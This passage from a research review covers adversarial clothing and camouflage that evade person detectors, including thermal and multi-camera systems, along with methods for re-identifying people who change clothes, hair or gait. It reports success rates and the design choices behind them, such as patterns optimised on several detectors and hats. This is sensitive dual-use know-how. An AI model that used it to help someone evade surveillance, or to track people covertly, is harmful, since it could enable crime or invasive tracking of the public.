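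The researchers also optimised textures against other detectors. The textures had a 93% success rate against Faster R-CNN and 70% against YOLOv3, though for YOLOv3 the researchers first had to shrink the images to half size. Both detectors found everyone in random colours.

Later tests of AdvTexture disagree widely. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 39% against YOLOv5 in a digital test, and 97% after repeating the pattern across all the clothing. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports 81% against YOLOv3. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 12% against Faster R-CNN, and 0.2% when the texture was optimised on YOLOv8 and tested on YOLOv9. All three groups were presenting their own methods, so they may have put less effort into getting good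 results from an older one. They also simulated different poses, distances and camera angles.

The overlap requirement explains part of the disagreement. Yan and colleagues' 12% success rate counts any "person" box with an intersection over union of at least 0.1 as a detection. The success rate rose to 37% when they required 0.3, and to 62% when they required 0.5. So in about half of all cases, Faster R-CNN had found the person but placed the box poorly, and a security guard watching the screen would still have seen an alert. Hu and colleagues required 0.5, so some of their 93% against the same detector may also consist of badly placed boxes. The requirement made hardly any difference for YOLOv8, where AdvTexture's success rate stayed between 27% and 28%.

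### People who walk past a camera

A success rate per frame can make clothing look more useful than it is. Someone who walks past a camera for three seconds may appear in 180 frames, and a detection in any of them could give the person away. Zhou and colleagues therefore optimised a pattern over whole walking sequences. They simulated a walking figure in a patterned shirt, trousers and hat, with software that calculates how fabrics of different weight and stiffness move. They then gave more weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident:

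L_seq = Σ_t w_t L_t, where w_t = exp(γ L_t) / Σ_k exp(γ L_k)

L_t is the detector's confidence in frame t, and γ sets how strongly the optimiser concentrates on the frames where that confidence is highest. If γ is 2, a frame with a confidence of 0.8 gets about 3.3 times the weight of a frame with 0.2. The optimiser therefore gains little by lowering the average through frames where confidence is already low.

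The detector was YOLOv3 with a threshold of 0.3, which is much harder to evade than the 0.7 in the T-shirt test. In digital tests, the outfit evaded detection in 94.7% of frames. The researchers then made the clothes and filmed someone wearing them from every side, in 48 videos of about three seconds each. They did the same with versions that lacked one part of the method.

| Version worn | Frames without a correct detection | Videos without any correct detection |
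|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 39.6% (19 of 48) |
| Optimised frame by frame | 71.3% | 4.2% (2 of 48) |
| No optimised pattern on the hat | 61.7% | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
| No cloth simulation | 56.6% | 2.1% (1 of 48) |

Even with the full method, the detector found the wearer at some point in 29 of the 48 videos. If the pattern had an independent 86% chance of hiding the wearer in each frame, the wearer would almost never get through 180 frames undetected. Yet 19 videos had no detections, so the failures were concentrated in the other 29, perhaps because some angles or lighting conditions suited the pattern better. A system that raises an alarm after a single detection would have caught the wearer in most of the videos, while one that waits for several, like the face recognition system that Zolfi and colleagues tested, would have caught fewer.

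The hat made a large difference, and the researchers suggest that detectors rely heavily on the head to find people. If so, a pattern worn only on the body leaves the head, one of the strongest clues, unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues report no physical result for ordinary clothes. This is a serious gap because their cameras looked down at about 65 degrees, and detectors may have trouble with people seen from above whatever they wear. In the digital tests, every older method became more successful as the camera angle got steeper, and the weakest rose from 7% at 40 degrees to 53% at 70 degrees. In the physical tests, the outfit made without cloth simulation succeeded in 57% of frames. The gain from 57% to 86% is good evidence for the method, but the 86% itself may be partly due to the camera position.

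### A second camera that records heat

Adding a thermal camera should defeat most patterned clothing, because a printed pattern changes colours while a thermal camera records heat. It also helps a detector at night. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, designed clothes to evade both visible-light and thermal cameras. Each spot on the garment could carry either an optimised colour or a material that changes the thermal image, but not both, so the software had to optimise the colours and the division of the surface together.

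Early fusion merges the two images before the network analyses them, middle fusion merges the features the network extracts, and late fusion merges the final predictions. Some systems run two separate detectors. Zhu and colleagues tested all four arrangements with a confidence threshold of 0.6 and a required overlap of 0.5. In the digital test, the optimised clothes succeeded 99.6% of the time on average, while plain clothes succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against every detector.

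Five volunteers then wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from all sides. The researchers collected 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images. The average success rate fell to 71.0%.

| Clothes worn | Early fusion | Middle fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11, visible | YOLOv11, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
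| Random pattern | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| Optimised pattern | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

The detectors missed people in ordinary clothes 14% of the time on average, so the pattern accounted for about 57 percentage points of the 71% miss rate. The random pattern had no effect on average.

The two YOLOv11 success rates, 61.2% and 64.4%, overstate how well the clothes would work against a system with separate detectors. Such a system can raise an alarm when either detector finds someone, so the wearer has to evade both at once. That could happen in anywhere from 26% to 61% of cases, depending on how often the two detectors fail together, or in about 39% if their failures were unrelated. A second camera might therefore still help considerably, even against clothing designed for both.

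Detectors that use only a thermal camera are also vulnerable. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that optimised clothing evaded YOLOv9 in 80% of cases indoors and 77% outdoors. Ordinary clothing evaded it in 7% of cases indoors and 8% outdoors, and clothing with a random thermal pattern in 27% and 23%. Unlike in Zhu and colleagues' test, the random pattern had a clear effect of its own.

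### Newer detectors and longer distances

Much of the best-known work targeted detectors from 2015 to 2018. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, describe the newest YOLO detector from Ultralytics, the company behind several of them. They call YOLO the most widely deployed family of real-time detectors in industry, although they have an obvious interest in promoting it. YOLO26 can output a single box per object, so it does not need to delete duplicates. The main alternatives are transformer-based detectors in the DETR family, such as RF-DETR, DEIMv2 and RT-DETRv4, which predict a set of objects directly.

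Wang and colleagues included YOLO26 and YOLOv13 in their digital tests. A texture that they optimised on YOLOv8 succeeded against YOLO26 63% of the time, compared with 76% against the older YOLOv5 and 97% against FCOS, a detector from 2019. The study's two transformer-based detectors, Deformable DETR and Conditional DETR, date from about 2021. *Vision Transformers* (2025), which tested patches made for CNN detectors on transformer classifiers, leaves RF-DETR and physical tests to future work.

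A newer detector can be easier to fool than an older one. The clothing that Yan and colleagues optimised on Faster R-CNN fooled YOLOv9, from 2024, in 56% of digital trials, compared with 40% for the much older YOLOv3.

A pattern's success can depend as much on the detector it was optimised on as on the detector it is used against. In *AdvSerial* (2026), patches optimised on YOLO detectors fooled Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time and Deformable DETR 16% to 62% of the time, while patches optimised on Deformable DETR fooled YOLO detectors about 74% of the time. The paper attributes this to differences in inductive bias and training between the detector families. Zhu and colleagues found an even larger asymmetry. Patterns optimised on any of their three fusion detectors succeeded against YOLOv11 at most 1% of the time, while one optimised on YOLOv11 succeeded against the early-fusion detector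 61% of the time. When they optimised one pattern on all of these systems, it succeeded in 76% to 99% of digital trials against four detectors it had not been optimised on. Somebody who doesn't know which detector a camera uses could therefore have a reasonable chance of fooling it, but only with a pattern optimised on several detectors.

Distance weakens the effect more than the headline figures suggest, because detectors miss more distant people whatever they are wearing. Wang and colleagues' digital results include a control for this, a camouflage-style pattern generated at random:

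| Distance from camera | AdvTiles | Random camouflage | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% | 79 |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% | 63 |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% | 29 |

At 9 metres, the random pattern achieves more than half of the remaining success rate. An older design, AdvCaT, succeeded 29.1% of the time at that distance, slightly less often than the random pattern.

### Ordinary camouflage

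Ordinary camouflage hides an outline. Where a dark coat meets a pale wall, a CNN's edge filters produce large values. If the coat matches the wall in colour, brightness and texture, the values along the boundary are close to zero, so the network has little shape to detect. People have trouble seeing the wearer for much the same reason. An optimised pattern is designed to lower the detector's "person" score, and it can do this with strong edges and bright colours that anyone would notice.

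Camouflage clothing has little effect when it doesn't match its surroundings. In Wang and colleagues' physical test, ordinary camouflage barely affected the detector from any angle. In the main digital test, which mostly used street scenes, the random camouflage pattern evaded YOLOv5 12.8% of the time. Someone wearing a woodland print still has a clear outline on a street, and their head and hands are visible. These tests can't show how well a detector would find someone lying still among matching leaves.

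Research on camouflaged object detection comes closer to that situation. *COD10K-C* (2026) describes the task as finding objects that blend into their surroundings, such as insects on bark or soldiers in ghillie suits. The software marks the object's pixels instead of drawing a box around it. The main collection of test images is COD10K. It has 5,066 images with camouflaged objects, and researchers use 3,040 for training and 2,026 for testing, according to *Modality-Specific Hierarchical Enhancement for RGB-D Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026).

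SINet, published by Fan and colleagues in 2020, was an early network for this task. It first searches for a likely region, then identifies the object within it. A common score for such networks is the structure measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the shape and layout of the area the network marks with a correct outline. On COD10K, *LAD-COD* (2026) reports scores of 0.776 for SINet, 0.838 for ZoomNet (2022) and 0.883 for SAM-Adapter (2023). *COD10K-C* reports that the best methods now score close to 0.90, so progress on this measure has slowed.

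Other measures are still improving. *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026) describes a system that processes the whole image, then up to three areas of it at higher resolution. The system raised the F-measure on COD10K from 0.839 to 0.877. This score combines the share of marked pixels that belong to the object with the share of the object's pixels that the system marked.

Specialised training seems important for detecting camouflage. SAM, a general model for outlining objects, scores only 0.730 on the structure measure in *CamoNAS* (2026), lower than SINet did in 2020. SAM-Adapter, which adapts the same model to more specific tasks, does much better. A surveillance system with a standard person detector may therefore miss a well-camouflaged person whom a specialised network would find.

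These scores are hard to translate into a chance of being seen. They measure how accurately the software outlines an object, so a moderate score could mean a rough outline of every object or a good outline of some and none of the rest. All 2,026 standard test images contain a camouflaged object, so the benchmark does not measure how many false alarms the software would raise on scenes with nothing hidden in them, which are most of what a security camera records. *COD10K-C* reports that moderate motion blur can reduce a model's Dice score, a measure of overlap between the marked area and the real object, from 0.73 to 0.55.

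### Does a pattern have to look strange?

A pattern that defeats the software is of limited use if a guard notices it immediately. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that optimised patterns often have saturated colours and high contrast, which makes them impractical in everyday life. Designers can restrict the colours and shapes to make a pattern look more natural, but this leaves the optimiser fewer ways to lower the detection score.

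Requiring a pattern to look like camouflage seems to reduce its effectiveness less than it used to. In Wang and colleagues' digital test against YOLOv5, AdvTexture succeeded 96.9% of the time when it covered all of the clothing. AdvCaT, a camouflage-style design from 2023, succeeded 73.6% of the time. AdvTiles also looks like camouflage, but it succeeded 97.5% of the time. It builds the pattern from many small pieces and optimises both the pieces and their arrangement, which allows more options within the same style. When people wore the clothes, AdvTiles succeeded more than 90% of the time at most angles, while AdvCaT's results varied greatly with the angle.

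Yan and colleagues tried to match clothing to the colours of its surroundings, for use against drones. A penalty for unsuitable colours and textures raised the colour similarity between clothing and background from 64% to 75%. With the penalty, the clothing still succeeded in 93% of digital trials against Faster R-CNN. The researchers do not report the success rate without it, so it is unclear whether blending in made the clothing less effective against the detector. Their computed colour similarity is also only a rough guide to whether a person would notice the wearer, and Wang and colleagues' four measures all concern the detector rather than human observers.

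Camouflage clothing that looks natural in one place can attract attention in another, such as a shopping centre. Long and colleagues avoided this problem with a garment that looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer activates a hidden pattern. They report success rates above 80% against visible-light and infrared detectors in several real settings. The pattern worked at viewing angles within 35 degrees and distances up to 30 metres. Farther away, it became less effective in visible light but still worked against infrared detectors. The 2020 T-shirt worked well only up to about 4 metres, but the two tests used different cameras, and the number of pixels a pattern fills probably matters more than distance.

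### Vehicles

A vehicle should be easier to hide with an optimised pattern than a person, because it does not fold or change its pose, so designers can simulate it more accurately. Athalye and colleagues misled a classifier from many angles with a texture printed on a model turtle. Yan and colleagues note that most physical attacks were designed for rigid or nearly rigid objects and carry over poorly to people. But cameras see vehicles at a wide range of distances, glossy paint reflects its surroundings, and the windows and wheels usually remain uncovered.

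Researchers have worked on optimised vehicle camouflage since at least 2019, when Zhang and colleagues published a method called CAMOU. Long and colleagues describe car stickers designed to deceive thermal detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches optimised on two detectors also worked against others. In one of its physical experiments, the researchers photographed printed images that already contained the patches. This tests whether a pattern still works after being printed and photographed, but not how reflections, curved bodywork or movement affect it.

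The success rates for clothing are a poor guide to how well paint could hide a car, because a detector uses different features to recognise cars and people. A convincing test would film the same vehicle in plain paint, an unoptimised pattern and the optimised one, from all sides and at several distances.

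## What still identifies a person after a change of clothes?

A plain new coat removes much of the information a person re-identification system uses to tell people apart, though it doesn't hide the wearer from a detector the way some patterned clothing can. On the two most common benchmarks, the best systems of 2026 rank the right person first in about 90% to 100% of searches when the clothes stay the same, and in about 60% to 75% when they change.

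Standard training encourages a network to rely on clothing. It usually combines two losses, which are quantities that the training tries to make as small as possible:

L_id = −log p(y)

L_tri = max(0, m + d(a, s) − d(a, o))

In the first loss, p(y) is the probability that the network assigns to the right person, so the loss is small when that probability is high. The second, the triplet loss, compares an image a with another image of the same person, s, and an image of somebody else, o. The distance between two embeddings is d. The loss is zero when o is farther from a than s is by at least the margin m.

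Suppose the cameras recorded everyone on a single afternoon. Images a and s show the same red coat, and image o shows a blue one. A network that measures only coat colour can bring both losses close to zero. In such data, the outfit predicts identity almost perfectly unless two people dress alike, and it fills far more of the image than the face does, so training does little to make the network learn anything else.

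### Datasets in which people change clothes

To measure the problem, researchers need images of the same people in different outfits. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three of the main datasets: PRCC, LTCC and DeepChange. CCVID, which Gu and colleagues released in 2022, contains video, so a system can also use movement.

| Dataset | Contents | People | Usual test |
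|---|---|---|---|
| PRCC | 33,698 images from 3 cameras | 221, with two outfits each | Same clothes and changed clothes, scored separately |
| LTCC | 17,119 images | 152, with up to 14 outfits each | Changed clothes, and a mixed gallery |
| DeepChange | 178,407 images from 17 outdoor surveillance cameras | 1,121 | Mixed gallery |
| CCVID | 2,856 video sequences | 226 | Changed clothes, and a mixed gallery |

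In a changed-clothes test, the gallery shows the person only in outfits that differ from the one in the probe. A mixed gallery can also include that outfit. Xiao and colleagues tested several systems under all three conditions, including CLIP-ReID, which does not account for clothing changes, and CAL, which does. The table gives their rank-1 accuracy.

| System | PRCC, same | PRCC, changed | PRCC, mixed | LTCC, same | LTCC, changed | LTCC, mixed |
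|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ReID | 100% | 61.5% | 99.5% | 84.7% | 36.2% | 76.7% |
| CAL | 100% | 54.3% | 99.5% | 81.5% | 39.8% | 73.8% |
| Two-stage prompts (their own) | 100% | 68.0% | 99.6% | 89.2% | 53.6% | 81.3% |

Tests that mix same-clothes and changed-clothes images almost hide the problem, because a single stored image of the person in the same outfit is enough for a correct top result. Their results do not reliably show how well a system recognises someone wearing clothes that are not in the gallery.

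Older networks lose even more. *MSP-REID* (He and Wan, 2026) reports that PCB, a CNN from 2018, falls from 99.8% to 41.8% on PRCC when people change clothes. Clothing explains only part of this drop. The viewpoint and lighting also change, because the same-clothes images come from one camera and the changed-clothes images from another.

These datasets record everyday changes of clothes, some of them small. Xiao and colleagues show a PRCC example in which the person has a new top but the same trousers. They point out that people may change clothes to avoid tracking, but nobody in their tests was trying to do so. Someone who was could also choose clothes that hide their build or look like another person's, so the changed-clothes scores probably overstate how well these systems would recognise people trying to evade them.

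### Removing clothing from the image

He and Wan write the goal of their training as a single expression to maximise:

I(Z; Y) − λ_c I(Z; C) − λ_h I(Z; H)

Z is the embedding, Y the person's identity, C the clothing and H the hairstyle. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and the two λ values set how heavily to penalise clothing and hair. The ideal embedding would reveal who someone is and nothing about what they are wearing. Mutual information is very hard to calculate for photographs, so practical methods use substitutes.

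The most direct approach is to remove the clothes from the image. A human parsing network labels each pixel as hair, face, arm, clothing and so on, and the software blanks out the clothed regions. In *QA-REID*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) feed the original image into one CNN and a version showing only areas such as the head and limbs into another. They then combine the two sets of features, using learned weights to set how much each contributes at each position.

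QA-ReID compares two people by matching small regions of one image with small regions of the other. It gives more weight to regions on the head and limbs, and little weight to a match unless each region is a good match for the other.

With changed clothes, the original image alone gave a rank-1 accuracy of 55.0% on PRCC and 34.0% on LTCC. Adding the masked image raised these to 58.2% and 37.5%, the learned combination raised them to 61.0% and 40.7%, and region matching raised them to 64.1% and 42.9%. Masking accounted for only about a third of the total improvement.

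Masking depends on the parser finding the clothes, which is difficult in a blurred or distant image. He and Wan argue that deleting the clothed regions entirely also removes the body's outline, proportions and pose. Their system, MSP-ReID, instead erases a random part of the clothing during training. On its own, this raised accuracy on PRCC from 55.2% to 56.7%.

*SCORE* (2026) describes methods that vary the colours and textures of clothing in the training images instead of deleting the clothing, so that an identity is no longer tied to a particular outfit. These methods need no parser when the system is in use, but the system can still use the cut of the clothes as a clue.

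### Penalising features that reveal the outfit

CAL, which Gu and colleagues published in 2022, leaves the image alone and changes the training. A small classifier first learns to name the outfit from the embedding. The training then holds the classifier fixed and adjusts the main network so that the classifier can no longer tell which of a person's outfits it is looking at. In simplified form, the loss for one image is:

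L_adv = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k

K is the number of outfits the person wears in the training data, and p_k is the probability the classifier gives to outfit k. For a person with two outfits, the loss is 1.55 if the classifier gives 0.90 to the correct outfit and 0.05 to the other, but falls to 0.74 if it gives 0.475 to each. The loss also penalises confusion with other people's outfits, so the network can't reduce it by discarding all information about the person.

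This method needs a label for every outfit and several outfits per person. With one outfit, K is 1, and the loss rewards the network for making that outfit easy to recognise. *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) notes that some people in LTCC have only one outfit. Even with enough outfits, one classifier's failure to identify them does not prove that the clothing information is gone, because another might still recover it.

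It is hard to tell from published scores how much the clothing penalty helps. He and Wan list CAL at 55.2% on PRCC and 40.1% on LTCC. The plain version of Wang and colleagues' network, which uses the same type of CNN and the same image size, scored 55.0% and 34.0%. In this comparison, the penalty helped on LTCC and made almost no difference on PRCC, but the two groups may have tuned their networks differently.

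### Separating clothing from identity

Another approach tries to find the part of the embedding that describes clothing and trains the network to leave it empty. In *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification*, Kim and Kim (2026) have GPT-4o describe what each person in the training images is wearing. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, turns these descriptions into lists of numbers. Their method finds the 16 main directions in which the lists vary, and a small transformer adjusts those directions to suit each image.

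If f is the embedding of an image and f_c is the part of it that lies along the clothing directions, the loss is the square of the cosine similarity between them:

L_ortho = ( f · f_c / (‖f‖ ‖f_c‖) )²

Because f_c is a projection of f, this simplifies to (‖f_c‖ / ‖f‖)². If the embedding has length 1 and its clothing part has length 0.6, the loss is 0.36. The loss is zero when the embedding has no clothing part.

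Adding this loss raised rank-1 accuracy from 70.6% to 74.4% on PRCC and from 52.2% to 56.1% on LTCC. The method assumes that clothing and identity lie in different directions, which may be only partly true. With 64 directions instead of 16, accuracy on LTCC fell to 53.0%, and Kim and Kim suggest the larger set may have captured identity as well. The system still confuses people who have a similar build, hairstyle or posture.

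Xiao and colleagues also separate identity from clothing, but they keep some of the clothing information. In the first stage of training, their system learns a set of numbers for each identity and another for each outfit, which act as made-up words in a text description. In the second stage, it trains the image network to match these descriptions. To handle changes of clothes, it averages each person's descriptions across all their outfits. Averaging gave 67.0% on PRCC and 52.0% on LTCC, compared with 64.9% and 48.0% when they masked the clothing words instead. A person's outfits may share something that helps to identify them, such as fit or style. That would help with everyday changes, but someone trying to evade recognition can dress differently from usual.

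The operator can also tell this system whether to expect a change of clothes. Deliberately choosing the wrong setting for people who had changed lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 61.4% on PRCC and from 52.0% to 48.5% on LTCC. A third setting is for when the operator doesn't know, which is usually the case when someone may be trying to avoid being found.

Nir and colleagues get similar results without removing anything. Their method, MINER, selects difficult training examples by grouping different people who look alike and picking two dissimilar outfits for each person. The network then has to match images of the same person in dissimilar clothes and separate images of different people who are easy to confuse.

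On PRCC, choosing look-alikes raised accuracy from 67.1% to 72.0%, while choosing dissimilar outfits raised it only to 67.5%. PRCC has only two outfits per person, so there is little to choose from. On a set of celebrity photographs with more varied clothing, choosing dissimilar outfits helped more than choosing look-alikes. Like CAL, the method needs outfit labels and at least two outfits per person.

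### Measuring the body underneath

Body shape seems an obvious cue for identifying people when clothing can't be relied on, since they can't change their height or leg length from one day to the next. Researchers often measure it by fitting SMPL, a three-dimensional model of the human body, to the image. SMPL describes a person's shape with a short list of numbers and their pose with a separate set, so the same person should get the same shape whether sitting or standing.

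*SAS-VPReID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates 10 numbers that describe a person's body shape in each frame of a video, smooths them over time, averages them and adds the result to the features from the image network. A penalty keeps the numbers close to those of an average body, because estimates from poor images can otherwise drift to implausible shapes.

The system was tested on drone and ground-camera recordings of 509 people, made in two sessions with different clothes in each. Adding body shape raised mean average precision (mAP) from 32.78% to 32.89%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. With an older shape module, mAP was 32.54%, lower than with no shape module.

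This was an extremely hard test of body shape, because the drones flew up to 120 metres high and some people appeared less than 10 pixels tall. The penalty may also have removed some of the differences between people that the system needed. Results at closer range are a little more encouraging. CLIP3DReID, which uses text and a 3D body model in training, scores 60.6% on PRCC and 42.1% on LTCC in Kim and Kim's comparison, about 5 and 2 points more than CAL. But it also differs from CAL in other ways, so body shape may not account for the whole gain.

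A competition using overhead depth cameras, which record distance instead of colour, shows how well shape can identify people under good conditions. With no faces visible, an entry called MINER ranked the right person first in 97.2% of searches from one depth recording to another, compared with 47.1% for the average entry. However, the participants did not change clothes, so the system could use the outline of a coat as well as the body under it.

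Body-shape methods depend on clothing revealing the body well enough to measure it. A fitted shirt does, but a long padded coat hides the waist, hips and shoulders. None of these experiments compares tight clothing with loose clothing or padding, which would be the most relevant test for deliberate disguise.

### How far systems have come by 2026

The table gives results for changed clothes from papers published in 2026. Ortho-ReID is Kim and Kim's system.

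| System | Type of network | PRCC, rank-1 | LTCC, rank-1 | LTCC, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-ReID | CNN | 64.1% | 42.9% | 21.3% |
| MSP-ReID | CNN | 65.1% | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Two-stage prompts | Medium-sized transformer | 68.0% | 53.6% | 27.2% |
| Ortho-ReID | Large transformer | 74.4% | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| MINER | Large transformer | 74.5% | 60.2% | 34.4% |

With mAP this low on LTCC, an investigator could identify the person but miss most of their movements.

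A network's size and earlier training seem to matter at least as much as how the method handles clothing. Nir and colleagues report that the large transformer behind MINER reaches 65.1% on PRCC and 54.6% on LTCC with an ordinary identity loss, which already matches or beats both CNN systems. DIFFER, a 2025 method that separates identity from clothing, scores 58.2% on LTCC with the large transformer and 36.5% with the smaller one that Xiao and colleagues use.

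Differences in how groups run their experiments can be larger still. Nir and colleagues retrained CLIP-ReID and got 17.5% on PRCC, while Xiao and colleagues got 61.5%, a gap several times larger than the gain from any remedy described here. Kim and Kim also point out that DIFFER's starting network already scored 54.6% on LTCC, while two other groups with the same settings got about 45%. They suspect a difference in the code. MINER's experiments follow DIFFER's code, so part of its lead on LTCC may have the same cause. Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable, and they mostly show gains of 3 to 10 points from handling clothing better.

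ReID-R is not directly comparable with the systems in the table. In *Thinking Before Matching*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained this vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to write out a comparison of two people before deciding whether they match. It only reorders five candidates selected by a conventional network, so it cannot succeed if the right person is not among them. It scored 46.4% on PRCC, slightly below the 48.1% of an earlier general-purpose system. The researchers wanted one model for many settings, and three of its four training datasets are standard ones that don't focus on changed clothes.

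All of these scores come from systems that trained on other people from the same dataset, or at least included that dataset in their training. A police force would have to use a system on new cameras and new people. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) tested this with CHIRLA, which contains recordings of 22 people in an office over seven months. It used DIFFER and SapiensID, a network that recognises faces and bodies together, without further training.

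In searches across different days, DIFFER ranked the right person first 30.9% of the time and SapiensID 35.5%, even though there were few people to choose from. SapiensID did so only 65.5% of the time when people reappeared within the same session, so clothing was not the only difficulty. The two systems returned the same top result in about a quarter of the searches across days, and more than a third of those shared results were wrong.

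General-purpose models may soon do better than specialised ones. The researchers merged the two systems' shortlists and had Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with no special training for this task, rank the candidates whenever the systems disagreed. Accuracy across days rose to 46.9%. Unlike ReID-R, this system could choose from up to 16 candidates, and the right person was among them in 84% of the disagreements.

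### Hair as a shortcut

When a network can no longer use clothing, it may rely on hair instead. According to He and Wan, parsers often label the face and hair together as "head", and systems then use the whole head to identify the person. Hair can be easier to see than the eyes or mouth in a distant image, but it is no longer a reliable cue once the person gets a haircut.

MSP-ReID uses an image generator to give each person in the training set short, medium and long hair, while keeping the face and the identity label the same. It also trains the network to give more weight to the face and limbs and less to the hair. The artificial hairstyles alone raised accuracy on PRCC from 55.2% to 61.0%, and the full system, which also erases parts of the clothes, reached 65.1%. On LTCC, the full system raised accuracy only from 40.1% to 41.6%.

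He and Wan did not separately test people who had changed their hair, so these gains do not show how well the system would handle a wig or a haircut. If most people in PRCC kept the same hairstyle, relying on hair should have helped there, and the improvement may partly come from more varied training images. A better test would compare the same people in the same clothes, with and without a new hairstyle.

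Other findings also suggest that systems use hair as a clue. Xiao and colleagues found that some of the numbers their system had learned for each identity formed groups based on sex, long hair and posture. In one of Dominguez-Dager and colleagues' examples, the vision-language model treated long hair as a sign that someone was a woman and moved the correct candidates down from ranks 2–4 to ranks 9–11.

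Researchers disagree about whether hair is a distraction. Wang and colleagues list hairstyle and carried belongings among the more stable cues, along with body shape and the way a person walks. This is reasonable for an ordinary person over a few days, but hair is one of the easiest things to change for someone who expects to be looked for, as Noyes and Jenkins' volunteers showed.

### Which cues are hardest to change

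None of these papers tests face, hair, body shape and carried items separately, so any ranking of them is a judgement from indirect evidence. The ranking here runs from most to least informative for a search across several days.

| Cue | How informative it is | How easily a person can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Very, if the image is sharp enough | Easy to cover, hard to change convincingly |
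| Hair | Moderately, even in a fairly coarse image | Easy to cut, dye or hide under a hat |
| Body shape | Moderately to weakly, because many people have a similar build | Hard to change, but loose clothes can hide it |
| Carried items | Weakly across days, though often strongly within an hour | Very easy to swap or leave behind |

The face is the first cue to consider because face recognition is so accurate on good images, but surveillance cameras often don't provide them. This may explain why SapiensID, which uses the face when it is visible, performs so unevenly. Its mAP is 72.6% on PRCC, well above DIFFER's 64.7%, but only 17.8% on LTCC, where DIFFER scores 31.6%. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues attribute such reversals to systems relying on different cues.

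Hair and body shape are harder to rank. Hair probably distinguishes more people in an ordinary crowd, and the small gains from 3D models suggest that current software gets little from body shape. But body shape is more useful than hair when people deliberately change their appearance, because they can cover their hair with a hat in seconds but can't make themselves 10 centimetres shorter.

Carried items are the least reliable cue. ReID-R treated a prominent bag as strong evidence that two blurred images showed the same person, which makes sense for two cameras on the same street but not for images from different weeks. Kim and Kim instead include accessories in their clothing descriptions, so their training pushes the network to ignore bags as well as coats.

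A person can also change several cues at once. Someone who puts on a different coat, a hat and a surgical mask and leaves their bag at home has hidden or replaced most of the evidence in the table. Combinations were especially effective against face recognition in Gibson and Smith's tests, and the same could be true of the whole body. A distant camera would then have little to identify the person by except their build and the way they move.

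## Does the way a person moves survive a change of appearance?

Gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk. It works well when people wear clothes of a different colour, but a thick coat or an unusual walk still causes many errors, partly because most gait systems also measure the outline of the body, which clothes can change.

People can also recognise someone by the way they move. *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait* (Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people could pick out themselves and their friends from films that showed only moving dots on the head and main joints. Software has to extract similar information about movement from ordinary video.

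### From a video to an embedding

*RobustGait* (2025) describes gait recognition as a two-step process. First, software separates the walking person from the background, which turns each frame into a silhouette. The software then aligns the silhouettes and scales them to a standard size, such as 64 by 44 pixels. In the second step, a network turns a sequence of perhaps 30 silhouettes into an embedding, and the system compares embeddings much as it would for faces.

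An early method averaged the silhouettes over one walking cycle:

G(x, y) = (1/T) Σ_t B_t(x, y)

B_t is 1 where the body covers a pixel in frame t and 0 elsewhere, and T is the number of frames. A pixel in the middle of the chest averages 1, while a pixel that a swinging leg covers in 12 of 30 frames averages 0.4. The average therefore contains both the person's build and some of their movement, and a network can use either. Newer networks take the individual frames as input. Some treat them as an unordered set, while others use convolutions across several frames to capture the order of movements.

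The main alternative to a silhouette is a skeleton, the estimated positions of the joints in each frame. *Human Body Pose Estimation for Gait Identification* (2023), a survey, points out that silhouettes can include clues from clothes and accessories, which skeletons mostly leave out. But a skeleton contains much less information than a silhouette, and the software has to guess where the hips and knees are under a long coat.

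### Bags and coats

Results on small indoor datasets can make the problem look closer to solved than it is. One such dataset, CASIA-B, shows 124 people walking normally, with a bag and in a coat. *MHRGait* (2026) reports that GaitTR, a skeleton method from 2023, identifies 94.7% of the normal walks, 89.3% of those with a bag and 86.7% of those in a coat.

Zou, Fan and colleagues (2023) built a harder test in *Cross-Covariate Gait Recognition*. They filmed 970 people under 53 walking conditions with 33 cameras, one of them directly overhead. The table gives rank-1 accuracy when the gallery shows each person walking normally. DeepGaitV2 uses plain silhouettes, while ParsingGait uses silhouettes divided into labelled parts, such as hair, face and left leg.

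| Condition | DeepGaitV2 | ParsingGait |
|---|---|---|
| Second normal walk | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| Bag | 75.4% | 86.1% |
| Thick coat | 53.5% | 66.8% |
| Standing still | 45.0% | 60.9% |

In the last row, DeepGaitV2 identified 45% of people who weren't walking at all, even though it is supposed to recognise movement. With 400 people in the test, guessing would be right 0.25% of the time, so it must have used their build, posture or clothes. Relying on these cues probably also explains why a coat reduces accuracy so much more than a bag, since a coat changes the outline of most of the body.

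### Gait against ordinary re-identification

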